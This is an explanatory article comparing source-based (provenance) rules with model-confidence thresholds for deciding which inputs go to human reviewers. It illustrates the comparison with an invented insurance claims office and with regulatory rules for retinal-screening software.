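# Sending inputs to human reviewers: rules based on where an input came from, compared with the model's own uncertainty

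## What a deferral policy decides, and how to measure one

Organisations that use software to read documents, sort images or answer questions usually send some inputs to a person, who checks the software's answer or works the case afresh. A deferral policy is the procedure for choosing those inputs. It may be a line in an operations manual or a trained statistical model, and an organisation can often change it without changing the software itself. Researchers have worked on the problem since at least 1970, often under the name selective classification, which means prediction in which the model may abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys that literature.

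Policies differ mainly in the information they use. Metadata are recorded facts about an input rather than its content, such as its source, file format, device, language or date. A provenance rule is a fixed rule that sends inputs to a human based on their metadata. People usually write these rules after studying where the system has made mistakes. A confidence score is a number computed from the model that is meant to be higher when the model's answer is more likely to be right. The simplest policy based on a confidence score sends every input that scores below a threshold to human review. Learning to defer trains a router to predict whether the model or the human will do better on each input and to choose between them accordingly.

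A rule based on where a photograph came from treats sharp and blurred photographs from the same source alike. A rule based on the model's confidence can separate them, but it doesn't send reviewers the photographs that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

### A claims office

An insurer's claims office receives 10,000 documents a week. A model reads each document and fills in the claim record, and a document counts as an error if its record is wrong. The office and its figures are invented.

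| Source | Documents a week | Model errors | Low-confidence documents | Errors among the low-confidence documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online forms | 7,000 | 140 | 400 | 40 |
| Scans | 2,000 | 200 | 300 | 110 |
| Phone photos | 1,000 | 250 | 300 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 1,000 | 300 |

The clerks' review budget, meaning the number or share of inputs that people can review, is 1,000 documents a week. They make errors on 4% of the documents they review, whatever the source. The score applies to the whole document. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that high confidence in each piece of text does not imply high confidence that an amount sits in the debit column rather than the credit column.

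The model errs on 2% of forms, 10% of scans and 25% of photos. Photos make up a tenth of the post and 42% of the errors, so a natural first rule is to send every photo to a clerk. That rule uses the budget exactly and catches 250 of the 590 errors. Sending all the low-confidence documents instead uses the same budget and catches 300. Sending a thousand documents picked at random would catch about 59.

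### Counting what a policy catches and what it lets through

The model's answer for each document is either right or wrong, and the policy either accepts it or sends it to review, so each document falls into one of four groups. Hendrickx and colleagues base their measures on the number of documents in each group.

| Policy | Errors reviewed | Correct answers reviewed | Errors accepted | Correct answers accepted |
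|---|---|---|---|---|
| All phone photos | 250 | 750 | 340 | 8,660 |
| All low-confidence documents | 300 | 700 | 290 | 8,710 |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model handles alone, here 90% under both policies. Selective risk is the model's error rate on those inputs. It is 3.8% (340 errors in 9,000 inputs) under the photo rule and 3.2% (290 in 9,000) under the confidence threshold, compared with 5.9% with no review. Error capture is the share of all the model's errors that are on inputs sent to review, here 42% for the photo rule and 51% for the threshold.

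Selective risk means little without coverage, because a policy can nearly always lower its selective risk by reviewing more. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that a comparison on accuracy alone will favour whichever policy rejects most. The usual remedy is to constrain one quantity and optimise the other. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) sets out two versions: fix the tolerable risk and maximise coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and minimise risk. The claims office faces the second, since its staffing limits how much it can review. When two policies use the same model and have the same coverage, the one with lower selective risk always has higher error capture, so either measure can be used to rank them.

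Scores that combine everything into one number need more care. One in the survey, called combined quality, adds the correct answers accepted to the errors reviewed and divides by the total. The photo rule scores 89.1% and the confidence threshold 90.1%, but reviewing nothing scores 94.1%. The measure counts a clerk's review of a correct document as heavily as a wrong payment, and few offices would consider the two equally bad.

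Error capture is also hard to measure in practice because its denominator includes errors nobody has seen. When the office accepts a document, it normally never learns whether the record was right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system with this problem, which learns its policy from human feedback that arrives late and only on the cases the policy deferred. To fill in the table above, an office needs a set of documents that someone has checked regardless of what the policy would have done with them. This can be a test set with known answers or an audit sample, meaning inputs picked at random for checking, including ones the policy would have accepted.

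A model's overall accuracy can't replace these measures. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and a threshold on that number determined which verdicts would go to a clinician. GPT-5.4 alone was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76% for model and reviewers together, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. GPT-5.4 would therefore need about a third more of clinicians' time, even though the two systems are almost equally accurate.

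### When review pays

Catching errors is worth something only if review costs less than the errors would have. Let q be the chance that the model's answer is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of one review, and r the reviewer's error rate, meaning the chance that the answer is still wrong after review. Accepting the answer unchecked costs (1 − q)L on average. Reviewing it costs c for certain and a further rL on average. Review is therefore the cheaper course when

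c + rL < (1 − q)L,

and dividing by L and rearranging gives

q < 1 − r − c/L.

Lonkar proves this for fields in financial documents, though nothing in the algebra depends on the kind of input.

Suppose a wrong record costs the claims office £200 on average, a review costs £4, and reviewers are wrong 4% of the time. The threshold for q is then 1 − 0.04 − 4/200 = 0.94. Reviewing any input costs £12 on average, £4 for the review and £8 for the errors that remain. Accepting a phone photo, with q at 0.75, costs £50 on average, so review saves £38. Accepting a scan, with q at 0.90, costs £20, so review saves £8. Accepting an online form, with q at 0.98, costs £4, so the office would lose £8 on every form it reviewed.

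The threshold can never rise above 1 − r, however much an error costs, because above that point the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the model. If the clerks reviewed all 7,000 forms and their answers replaced the model's, there would be about 280 errors instead of 140. If an error costs less than about £4.17, the right-hand side of the condition is negative and no document is worth a £4 review.

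Two older results are special cases of this condition. If the reviewer never errs, it reduces to Chow's rule of 1970, under which a model abstains when its chance of error exceeds the relative cost of abstaining. If review is free, it becomes the rule that *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives for learned deferral, under which the model hands over a case when the human's chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence.

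At the claims office, scans and photos both meet the condition as groups, which sends 3,000 documents to clerks who can review only 1,000. Lonkar adds a cap on the share of documents reviewed, or on reviewers' hours if some cases take longer than others. Under a cap on the number of documents, the office should start with those where review saves most. If L, c and r are the same for every document, these are the ones with the lowest q. If they differ, reviewing a large claim with a fairly confident reading may save more than reviewing a small one with a doubtful reading, and no single confidence threshold will be right for both.

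The value of q depends on which documents it is averaged over. A policy based only on whether a document is a phone photo must use 0.75 for every photo. One that also uses the score can use 0.50 for the 300 low-confidence photos and 0.86 for the other 700. All three figures are correct, but the finer ones give the office more to rank by, as long as the scores still correspond to the same values of q as when they were measured.

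The weakest assumption in the example is that reviewers err on 4% of cases under either policy. Chatrath and colleagues caution that reviewers' success rate may change with the policy, because a selective policy may send them systematically harder cases. Their figures assume that reviewers resolve 90% of whatever reaches them, and under that assumption no policy in their study could bring the combined system above 90%. In the claims office, adding the clerks' 40 mistakes to the model errors that were accepted gives 380 wrong records a week under the photo rule and 330 under the confidence threshold. If the documents that confuse the model also confuse people, so that clerks err on 9% of the low-confidence pile and still on 4% of the photos, both policies produce 380 wrong records a week.

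Lonkar recommends that an office measure this by recording how often reviewers correct a machine error, accept one, change a correct answer to a wrong one, or cannot settle the case. The single number r combines most of these rates.

### Where the decision sits

Hendrickx and colleagues call the component that decides whether to abstain a rejector, and the model that produces answers a predictor. They sort the field into three designs according to how the two connect. (Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, makes do with two, abstention attached to a classifier and abstention merged into it.)

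A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor and does not use the predictor's output. Most examples in the survey are outlier detectors, which reject inputs unlike the training data. For example, a model that scores sleep stages was trained only on adults. Its accuracy was 77.7% on adult data and 66.8% on children's data, and an outlier detector rejected most of the children. This kind of filter works with any predictor, including one already in use, and the predictor doesn't have to run on rejected inputs. However, the filter has less information to use. It can detect rare inputs, but it will usually miss an ordinary-looking input that could be read two ways, because the evidence of ambiguity is in the predictor's output.

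Provenance rules are separated rejectors too, but a typical separated rejector is built without reference to the predictor's mistakes, whereas people normally write a provenance rule in response to them. The photo rule doesn't use the model's output when deciding where to send an input, but somebody wrote it because the model had done badly on photos. In the sleep study, a rule of "send all children to a technician" would have done much the same job as the outlier detector, if patients' ages were on file and someone knew the training data held only adults. The survey notes that a model's users may not know what its training data contained.

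A dependent rejector uses the predictor's output, usually a confidence score, and abstains when the score falls below a threshold. Confidence thresholds are the standard case. An office can add one to an existing model, even if it cannot inspect the model's inner workings, and can move the threshold when staffing changes without retraining anything. Hendrickx and colleagues name two drawbacks. The rejector is only as good as the score, whose quality is hard to evaluate, and the predictor is normally trained without accounting for the rejector, so part of its training goes toward cases that a person will end up handling.

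An integrated rejector is a single model that has abstaining as one of its possible outputs. Because it is trained to predict and abstain at the same time, it can abstain on hard regions of the input space and become more accurate elsewhere. This can make it perform better than designs whose parts were built separately. However, changing the rejection rate can mean retraining the whole model, which is inconvenient when the number of available reviewers changes.

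Learned deferral can take more than one of these forms. Many methods train the model and router together, which makes them integrated. Ruggieri and Pugnana also describe methods that take the model as given and train only the router, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists deferral learned after the predictor as a separate line of work. Such a router is closer to a dependent rejector and can be added to a model already in use.

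Unlike the other approaches, learned deferral accounts for the human reviewer's errors on each case, and it may add a penalty for consulting the reviewer. Ordinary rejection usually assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining, regardless of what happens next. For the claims office, learned deferral would mean replacing the flat 4% with an estimate for each document. Those estimates require clerks' answers on every kind of document, but under the photo rule the clerks have seen only photos.

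## Rules drawn from where past errors occurred

A provenance rule can be as short as "send every phone photo to a clerk", and its supporters see this as its main strength. A claims manager or an auditor can read the rule, dispute it and ask for a different one without knowing how the model works. A confidence threshold gives them less to discuss. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues, 2023) points out that a low score can identify doubtful cases but does not explain what they have in common. A rule that names photos also suggests a remedy, since the office can ask customers to use the online form instead.

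To write such a rule, an office needs a record of which past answers were wrong, but no information from inside the model. This is useful when the office buys the model from a supplier, who may provide answers without scores or change how the scores work in the next release. Because the rule applies before the model runs, the office does not have to pay for machine readings of photos that clerks will read from scratch, or send those photos to an outside company.

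The rule does not depend on the model's confidence, so it can catch errors the model makes with high confidence. In the claims office, the photo rule sends clerks the 100 photos a week that the model confidently misreads, all of which the confidence threshold accepts. The photo rule does not catch such errors on forms and scans.

### Building the error table

The office starts with documents whose correct records it knows. To get them, it might draw 1,000 documents at random from a week's post and have clerks fill in each record without seeing the model's answer. Ordinary review is not accurate enough for this. The model's true error rate on forms is 2%, but a clerk who errs on 4% of forms would disagree with the model on nearly 6%. Two clerks should therefore read each document, with a third to settle disagreements.

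The office then sorts the sample by metadata value and counts the errors in each group. If the sample happens to mirror the week exactly, the table looks like this:

| Source | Documents sampled | Model errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online forms | 700 | 14 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.3% |
| Scans | 200 | 20 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| Phone photos | 100 | 25 | 25% | 17.5% to 34.3% |

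The last column allows for the luck of the draw. It uses the Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a sample. For an observed error rate p in n documents, the ends of the range are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The range for photos lies wholly above the range for scans, so the office can be fairly sure that photos really are worse.

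Ten errors in 100 scans would give the same 10% estimate as 20 in 200, but with a wider interval, from 5.5% to 17.4%. At the costs assumed earlier, review saves money only where the model errs on more than 6% of documents, so a sample of 100 would not rule out a loss from reviewing scans. The interval for the sample of 200 starts at 6.6%, which makes a loss unlikely.

The office can't estimate error rates precisely from very small groups. Five errors in 20 documents is a 25% error rate with an interval from 11% to 47%. The office should set a minimum group size before it looks at the results, and either merge smaller groups or collect more documents from them. Random sampling is slow to provide enough documents from rare sources, because a device that sends 1% of the post contributes only about ten documents to a sample of 1,000. Drawing a fixed number of documents from each source solves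 this, as long as the office weights the groups by their true shares when it calculates the overall error rate.

With only three sources, one is unlikely to look bad by chance, but the risk grows once the office also groups inputs by branch, language, device and weekday. Suppose it tests 40 groups, none of them worse than the rest, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. It should expect two false alarms, and if the tests are independent, it has an 87% chance of at least one. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, here lowering it from 5% to 0.125%. The stricter standard will also miss some groups that are truly weak.

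Finally, the office ranks the remaining groups by error rate and takes them from the top until the review budget runs out. The photos use up the clerks' budget of 1,000 documents exactly, but such an exact match is rare. If the clerks could review 1,500 documents, they would have room for only 500 of the 2,000 scans. The office could review 500 scans at random and catch about 50 more errors, or look for another field that separates the bad scans from the good ones.

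### Searching for groups automatically

Checking every combination of source, branch and language by hand soon becomes impractical. Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021), in *FreaAI*, describe a program from IBM that does the search. It needs only a set of test records, the correct answers and the model's answers. It will search any column it receives, including content such as an applicant's age, so an office that wants a provenance rule should supply only metadata. The version in the 2023 paper works as follows:

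1. Mark each test record as right or wrong, according to the model's answer.
2. List every combination of one, two or three columns. Thirteen columns give 377 combinations.
3. For each combination, fit a decision tree, which divides the records by a series of questions such as "is it a scan?" and "did it come from the Leeds branch?". The tree's target is whether the model was right.
4. Keep the tree's final groups that contain enough records and have accuracy well below the average.
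5. Discard any group whose poor accuracy could easily be due to chance.

The 2021 version found that a model predicting people's incomes from census data was 85% accurate overall, but only 80% accurate for ages 33 to 64 and 67% accurate for people in one class of employment who worked 40 to 43 hours a week.

The test in step 5 compares each group with a random draw of the same size. Suppose the model is right on K of N test records, and on k of the n records in the group. In a random draw of n records, the probability of exactly x right answers is

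C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up this probability for every x from 0 to k gives the p-value, the chance that a random draw would do as badly as the group or worse. Statisticians call this a hypergeometric test.

In an example from Ackerman and colleagues, a model trained on German credit data was right for 230 of 300 test records, or 77%. In one group it was right for 14 of 21, or 67%. The group's p-value was 0.193, meaning that nearly one in five random draws of 21 records would have accuracy that low. A group twice the size with the same accuracy, 28 right out of 42, would have a p-value of about 0.04. The test therefore favours larger groups, which Ackerman and colleagues welcome because small groups are more likely to be artefacts.

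Even with the test, groups need a minimum size. If a model is right 98% of the time, two random records would both be wrong only about once in 2,500 draws, so a group of two wrong records easily passes. Some of the groups reported in 2021 contained only two or three records, which is too few to base a policy on.

On one dataset of 2,159 records, the trees produced 1,640 weak groups that passed the test at the 5% level, many of them overlapping. The 2023 paper therefore adds a step that selects which groups to use in the rule. It treats the choice as a set-cover problem, where the aim is to cover as many errors as possible without exceeding the review budget. The method is greedy, meaning that at each step it takes the group that adds the most new errors for each new correct answer, without planning ahead.

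Suppose the search at the claims office returns three groups, shown here with weekly numbers. Of the 500 documents that are not in English, none are faxes and 200 are photos from the messaging app. Those 200 photos contain 120 errors.

| Group | Documents | Errors | New errors per new correct answer, at the start | The same, after the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos sent by messaging app | 400 | 160 | 0.67 | chosen |
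| Documents not in English | 500 | 160 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Faxed scans | 300 | 90 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The program selects the app photos first. Non-English documents originally ranked second, but the photos already include most of their errors, so the program selects faxes next. It then fills the rest of the review budget with the 300 remaining non-English documents. This rule catches 290 errors, compared with 250 for the plain photo rule, and takes clerks the same amount of time.

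It is also harder to explain than the photo rule, and a real search may combine dozens of groups. Ackerman and colleagues accept that a union of all the groups found would probably not be readable, even though each group is. Readability is therefore a reason to keep rules short, and an office that extends the search to catch a few more errors loses some of the benefit of having a rule.

### Accidents of the search

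The figure of 290 errors is also probably too high. A search for groups with high past error rates will pick some that were merely unlucky, and their error rates will be lower on next month's post. In the German credit data, for example, the trees proposed 639 groups, of which 185 passed at the 5% level and 90 at the 1% level. The model had made only 70 errors on those records, so many of the groups must have been different descriptions of the same mistakes. The 2021 paper left correction for multiple testing to later work and described its p-value as an initial sanity check.

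In 2023 the IBM team randomly split each of four datasets ten times, using 70% of the records to train the model, 15% to build the rules and 15% to evaluate them. The rules covered noticeably fewer errors on the evaluation records than on the records used to build them, and the team concluded that the groups might be too specific to the latter. On three of the datasets, the rules still had a better combined score than a confidence threshold.

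A defender of provenance rules can accept all this and propose splitting the labelled sample in half. The office can search one half as widely as it likes, then test only the final rule on the other half, where it has no multiple testing to correct for. Splitting leaves fewer labels for each step, and each half of a 1,000-document sample would contain about 50 photos. The office can also narrow the search by asking clerks who know the post to name a few suspect sources before anyone looks at the errors, since a short list chosen in advance produces few chance patterns.

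### Easy and hard cases in the same group

An objection that is harder to answer is that a group average hides large differences within the group, such as the gap between the low-confidence photos and the rest. Under the photo rule, clerks spend hours checking 700 photos with a 14% error rate, while 300 low-confidence scans with a 37% error rate go unchecked.

Reviewing the better photos is worthwhile, since their 14% error rate is well above the 6% at which review becomes worthwhile, but it leaves the clerks no time for the scans. The office can reduce the resulting loss by dividing the groups further, perhaps by image resolution or by the app that sent the photo. However, each division leaves fewer labeled examples per group. A hundred sampled photos spread over ten phone models leaves only ten for each. Some causes of error, such as a crease across the total, also appear in no metadata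 field, so the office can't use metadata to group photos by them.

### Whether people understand the groups

Some search methods return a collection of examples with no definition, so a person has to work out what the examples share. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot, then among the best algorithms for grouping images that a model tends to get wrong. For comparison, they made groups of the model's errors, chosen at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 20 images from each of 12 groups and described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on.

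To check a description, the researchers gathered up to 40 images that fitted it. They counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that type of object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random ones. Only the difference between Domino and the random groups was statistically significant.

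Students' descriptions were no more reliable for groups that looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms look for errors, so they may collect the snowy scenes that the model got wrong and leave out many others that it got right. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups.

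These results are weaker evidence against provenance rules than they may seem. The study excluded methods that rely on recorded group labels, and nobody has to guess what "phone photo" means. The office can look up every photo, including those the model read correctly, so the error rate it calculates covers the whole group. FreaAI's groups also have exact definitions. People may still be wrong about why the model does badly on a group. The model might misread photos because of poor light, or because customers tend to photograph handwritten receipts. The rule catches the same errors either way, but the office needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

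Later tools focus on checking descriptions of where a model fails. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer. A user names a property of a text, and a language model labels the whole dataset for it, so the user can measure the error rate across all texts with that property. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) offers something similar for software that detects objects in images. It drafts an explanation of each group on which the software performs poorly, and experts can test their own ideas by typing a description.

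Such labels can define groups that no metadata field records. But a deferral policy that used them would lose some of the advantages of a provenance rule, because another model, which also makes mistakes, would have to read each input first. Most developers seem not to use them. Yang and colleagues examined 20 popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations, and found 17 criteria for dividing up data. Almost all came from existing metadata or simple calculations such as text length.

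### A rule in force: named cameras

Medical software already operates under rules of this kind. LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) is one of several AI products that examine photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Its American label, in Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, limits clinics to images from a single camera, the Topcon NW400, and excludes scanned pictures. If the software gives no result, the clinic should test the patient again or refer them to an eye-care provider.

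The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which of these products may be sold. On 2 July, FDA (2026) cleared a competitor, iPredict-DR, for use with a different camera, the iCare DRSPlus. The clearance doesn't cover images from any other camera, even sharp ones that the software might classify with high confidence. iPredict-DR also checks image quality and recommends referral to an eye professional when the images are too poor to analyse.

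These rules rest on different evidence than the photo rule does. The maker has to show that the software works on the named camera, and every other camera stays off the list until someone shows the same for it, even if there is no evidence that the software fails on it. The federal regulation on such software, in eCFR's *Title 21*, requires makers to describe how imaging hardware is likely to affect performance, measure how results vary with the camera and the operator, and give a confidence interval for every performance figure. In the iPredict-DR trial, the software detected 184 of 215 patients with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 85.6% (Wilson interval 80.3% to 89.7%).

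Changing a camera rule takes more work than changing an office manual, but a maker can do it by testing the new camera and getting the FDA's permission. FDA (2024) allowed another product, AEYE-DS, to use a handheld camera, the Optomed Aurora, as well as the Topcon NW400, after its maker ran two studies of the new camera with 317 and 362 people.

A table of errors by camera can show whether a restriction is justified for a particular product. *Assessment of Correlation Between Diabetic Retinopathy and Metabolic Biomarkers Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EyeCheckup system's sensitivity to more than mild disease was 95.7% with a Canon camera, 95.2% with a Topcon and 90.5% with the handheld Optomed. The Optomed figure comes from 126 patients with the disease and has an interval from 84% to 95%, so the true gap could be very small. The system also raised the fewest false alarms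 on Optomed images, so part of the gap may arise because it flags disease less readily on them. *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports uniform performance across cameras for a different system. A restriction that protects patients with one product could therefore send them to specialists for no benefit if applied to another.

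## Letting the model's confidence decide

A confidence threshold sorts documents one at a time, so nobody has to decide in advance which sources or devices to watch. The model's confidence score can reflect faults that no metadata field records, such as creases. An office that can review 1,000 documents a week can also start before it has labelled any, by sending clerks the 1,000 with the lowest scores each week.

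There is also a mathematical argument for this approach. If every confidence score equals the true chance that the model's answer is right, no other policy using the same information will do better on average.

### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow set out the argument in 1970. Let e(x) be the chance that the model is wrong on document x, L again the cost of an error, and k the full cost of a review, which is c + rL in the earlier notation. A policy sets a(x) to 1 if it accepts the model's answer and to 0 if it hands the document over. The average cost per document is

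E[a(x)e(x)L + (1 − a(x))k],

where E means the average over all documents. The decision on one document doesn't change the cost of any other, so the office can minimise the cost of each one separately. It should therefore accept when

e(x) < k/L.

This is the earlier cost condition applied to each document instead of each source, so the claims office's threshold is still a 0.94 chance of being right.

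An office with a fixed review budget should start with the documents most likely to be wrong. Suppose a policy accepts a document with a 30% chance of error and reviews one with a 10% chance. Swapping them takes the clerks no more time and lowers the expected number of accepted errors by 0.2. A similar swap improves any policy that accepts a document more likely to be wrong than one it reviews. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that a threshold is also optimal for an office that fixes a tolerable risk and maximises coverage. They show that in all these cases a score only has to rank inputs in the same order as their true expected losses, as long as the office sets the threshold to match the score.

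A confidence-based rule tolerates a good deal of inaccuracy in the model's probability estimates. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The model should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answer no if it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. It should answer yes whether its estimate is 0.88 or 0.96.

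Errors in the model's confidence matter when they move inputs across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

### Computing a score

A typical classifier produces one raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people often read as probabilities. Suppose a model sorts claims into theft, fire and water damage:

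| Claim | Theft | Fire | Water | Top-class probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.95 |

The top-class probability is the largest of the three numbers. The margin is the gap between the two largest logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the answers. Its formula is

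H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and a higher value means less confidence. The top-class probability can't separate the two claims. The margin ranks B as the safer one because its runner-up is weaker, while entropy ranks A as safer because its probability is less spread out.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that a threshold on the top-class probability is optimal if, for each input, that probability equals the chance that the model is right. A threshold on the margin between the top two answers is optimal if those answers also hold nearly all the probability. Neural networks often fail the first condition, and in Heng and Soh's experiments the margin generally did better than the top-class probability.

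Other scores compare several predictions for the same input. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. One measure of their disagreement is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two networks both give "yes" a probability of 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, the result is zero. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 but the disagreement is 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69.

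Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so some methods get varied predictions from one. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network on each pass, while test-time augmentation runs the network on altered copies of the input. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, compared the two on software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Each method was scored on how well its uncertainty separated right from wrong pixels, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random. Test-time augmentation with six flips and rotations scored 0.881, against 0.722 for dropout with 30 passes, and ran about three times as fast.

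With a language model, the user can ask the same question many times. The model picks its words partly at random, so its answers may differ. The share that agree with the most common answer serves as the confidence score. If 31 of 50 answers are "accurate", the score is 0.62. For longer answers, the software must first group those that mean the same thing. This method works without access to the model's internal numbers, but it multiplies the running cost. Also, a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a high score.

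### The risk–coverage curve and guarantees

To compare scores, researchers sort a labelled test set from the highest score to the lowest and accept more and more of it, recording the error rate on the accepted inputs at each step. Plotting this error rate, the selective risk, against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. A good score keeps the curve low until coverage is nearly complete. The claims office has two points on its curve, 3.2% risk at 90% coverage and 5.9% at full coverage.

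The office can read a threshold off the curve, but the error rate at that point comes from a limited sample and may be low by chance. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that accounts for this. It needs a set of labelled inputs not used in training, usually called calibration data, and an acceptable chance of failure, δ.

1. Sort the calibration data by score and pick a candidate threshold.
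2. Count the accepted inputs, m, and the errors among them, k.
3. Find the highest plausible error rate, b. This is the rate at which a sample of m inputs would contain k or fewer errors with probability δ, so it solves Σ C(m, j) bʲ(1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k.
4. If b is below the target, try a looser threshold. Otherwise try a stricter one.

Each attempt could succeed by chance, so the procedure divides δ by the number of attempts. It halves the range of candidates each time, so it needs only about ten attempts for 1,000 inputs.

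Suppose the office labels 1,000 documents and its threshold accepts 900 of them, with 29 errors. The observed error rate is 3.2%. If the office fixed the threshold in advance, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4.4%. If it found the threshold through a ten-step search, that upper limit is 5.1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of them. They used about 5,000 photographs to set the thresholds and another 5,000 to check the results, with δ set to 0.1%.

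| Target error rate | Guaranteed limit | Error rate on new photographs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.98% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it no longer holds if that distribution changes. It also covers only the average error rate over accepted inputs, and the rate on accepted photos can be far higher.

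Later methods try to give up less coverage. One of them, *LEC* (2025), picks the loosest threshold at which the number of accepted errors, plus one, is no more than the target share of accepted answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which this rule misses its target. As the threshold loosens, each additional right answer makes the condition easier to meet, and each additional wrong one makes it harder. A threshold can therefore fail the test while a looser one passes by luck, and picking the loosest threshold that passes tends to select these lucky passes.

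Wang and colleagues start instead from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, and loosen it by a limited number of steps. For example, if the target error rate is 5% and the safe threshold accepts half of all documents with an error rate of 3%, then by their formula an office with 1,000 calibration documents could extend the threshold past only seven more of them. The guarantee is also weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's, because it holds on average over the calibration samples an office might have drawn, so the particular threshold the office gets may still miss the target. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers a lighter method, but its guarantee relies on a large calibration set.

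### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that the model is right on 80% of the inputs that score 0.8. Calibration does not measure how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The claims model is right on 94.1% of documents, so a score of 0.941 for every document would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the clerks choose what to review.

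In the other direction, an office can change every score without changing the order:

| Document | Original score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.50 |

If clerks have time to review two documents, they review D and E under either set of scores. The rescaling matters only if the office sets its threshold based on costs. With a threshold of 0.94, two documents go to review under the original scores and three under the rescaled ones. An office that uses Chow's rule therefore needs calibrated scores, at least near the threshold, while one that reviews a fixed number of documents only needs scores that rank them well.

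*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a real score falls short of a perfect ranking, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. A perfect ranking is 100% accurate at any coverage c up to the model's overall accuracy a, and its accuracy is a/c beyond that. At the claims office, it would put all 590 errors at the bottom of the list, and clerks could catch them with 590 reviews. At 90% coverage, its accuracy would be 100%, compared with 96.8% for the real score, so the gap is 3.2 percentage points.

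They trace the gap to five sources. Some inputs don't contain enough information to settle the answer, and some models are too simple for the task. The confidence score may rank inputs in the wrong order. A finite test sample adds random variation, and the last source combines imperfect training with distribution shift. Recalibration that preserves the ranking can't correct it, so at a given coverage the policy accepts the same inputs as before.

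The most common recalibration method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant before applying softmax. This can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence when there are more than two possible answers. Claims A and B above both have a top-class probability of 0.60, but dividing their logits by 2 changes these to 0.47 and 0.46. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on photographs in 100 classes and found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging reorders the inputs. Maganti also found that temperature scaling did not improve deferral, but this is weaker evidence because the scaling barely changed the calibration.

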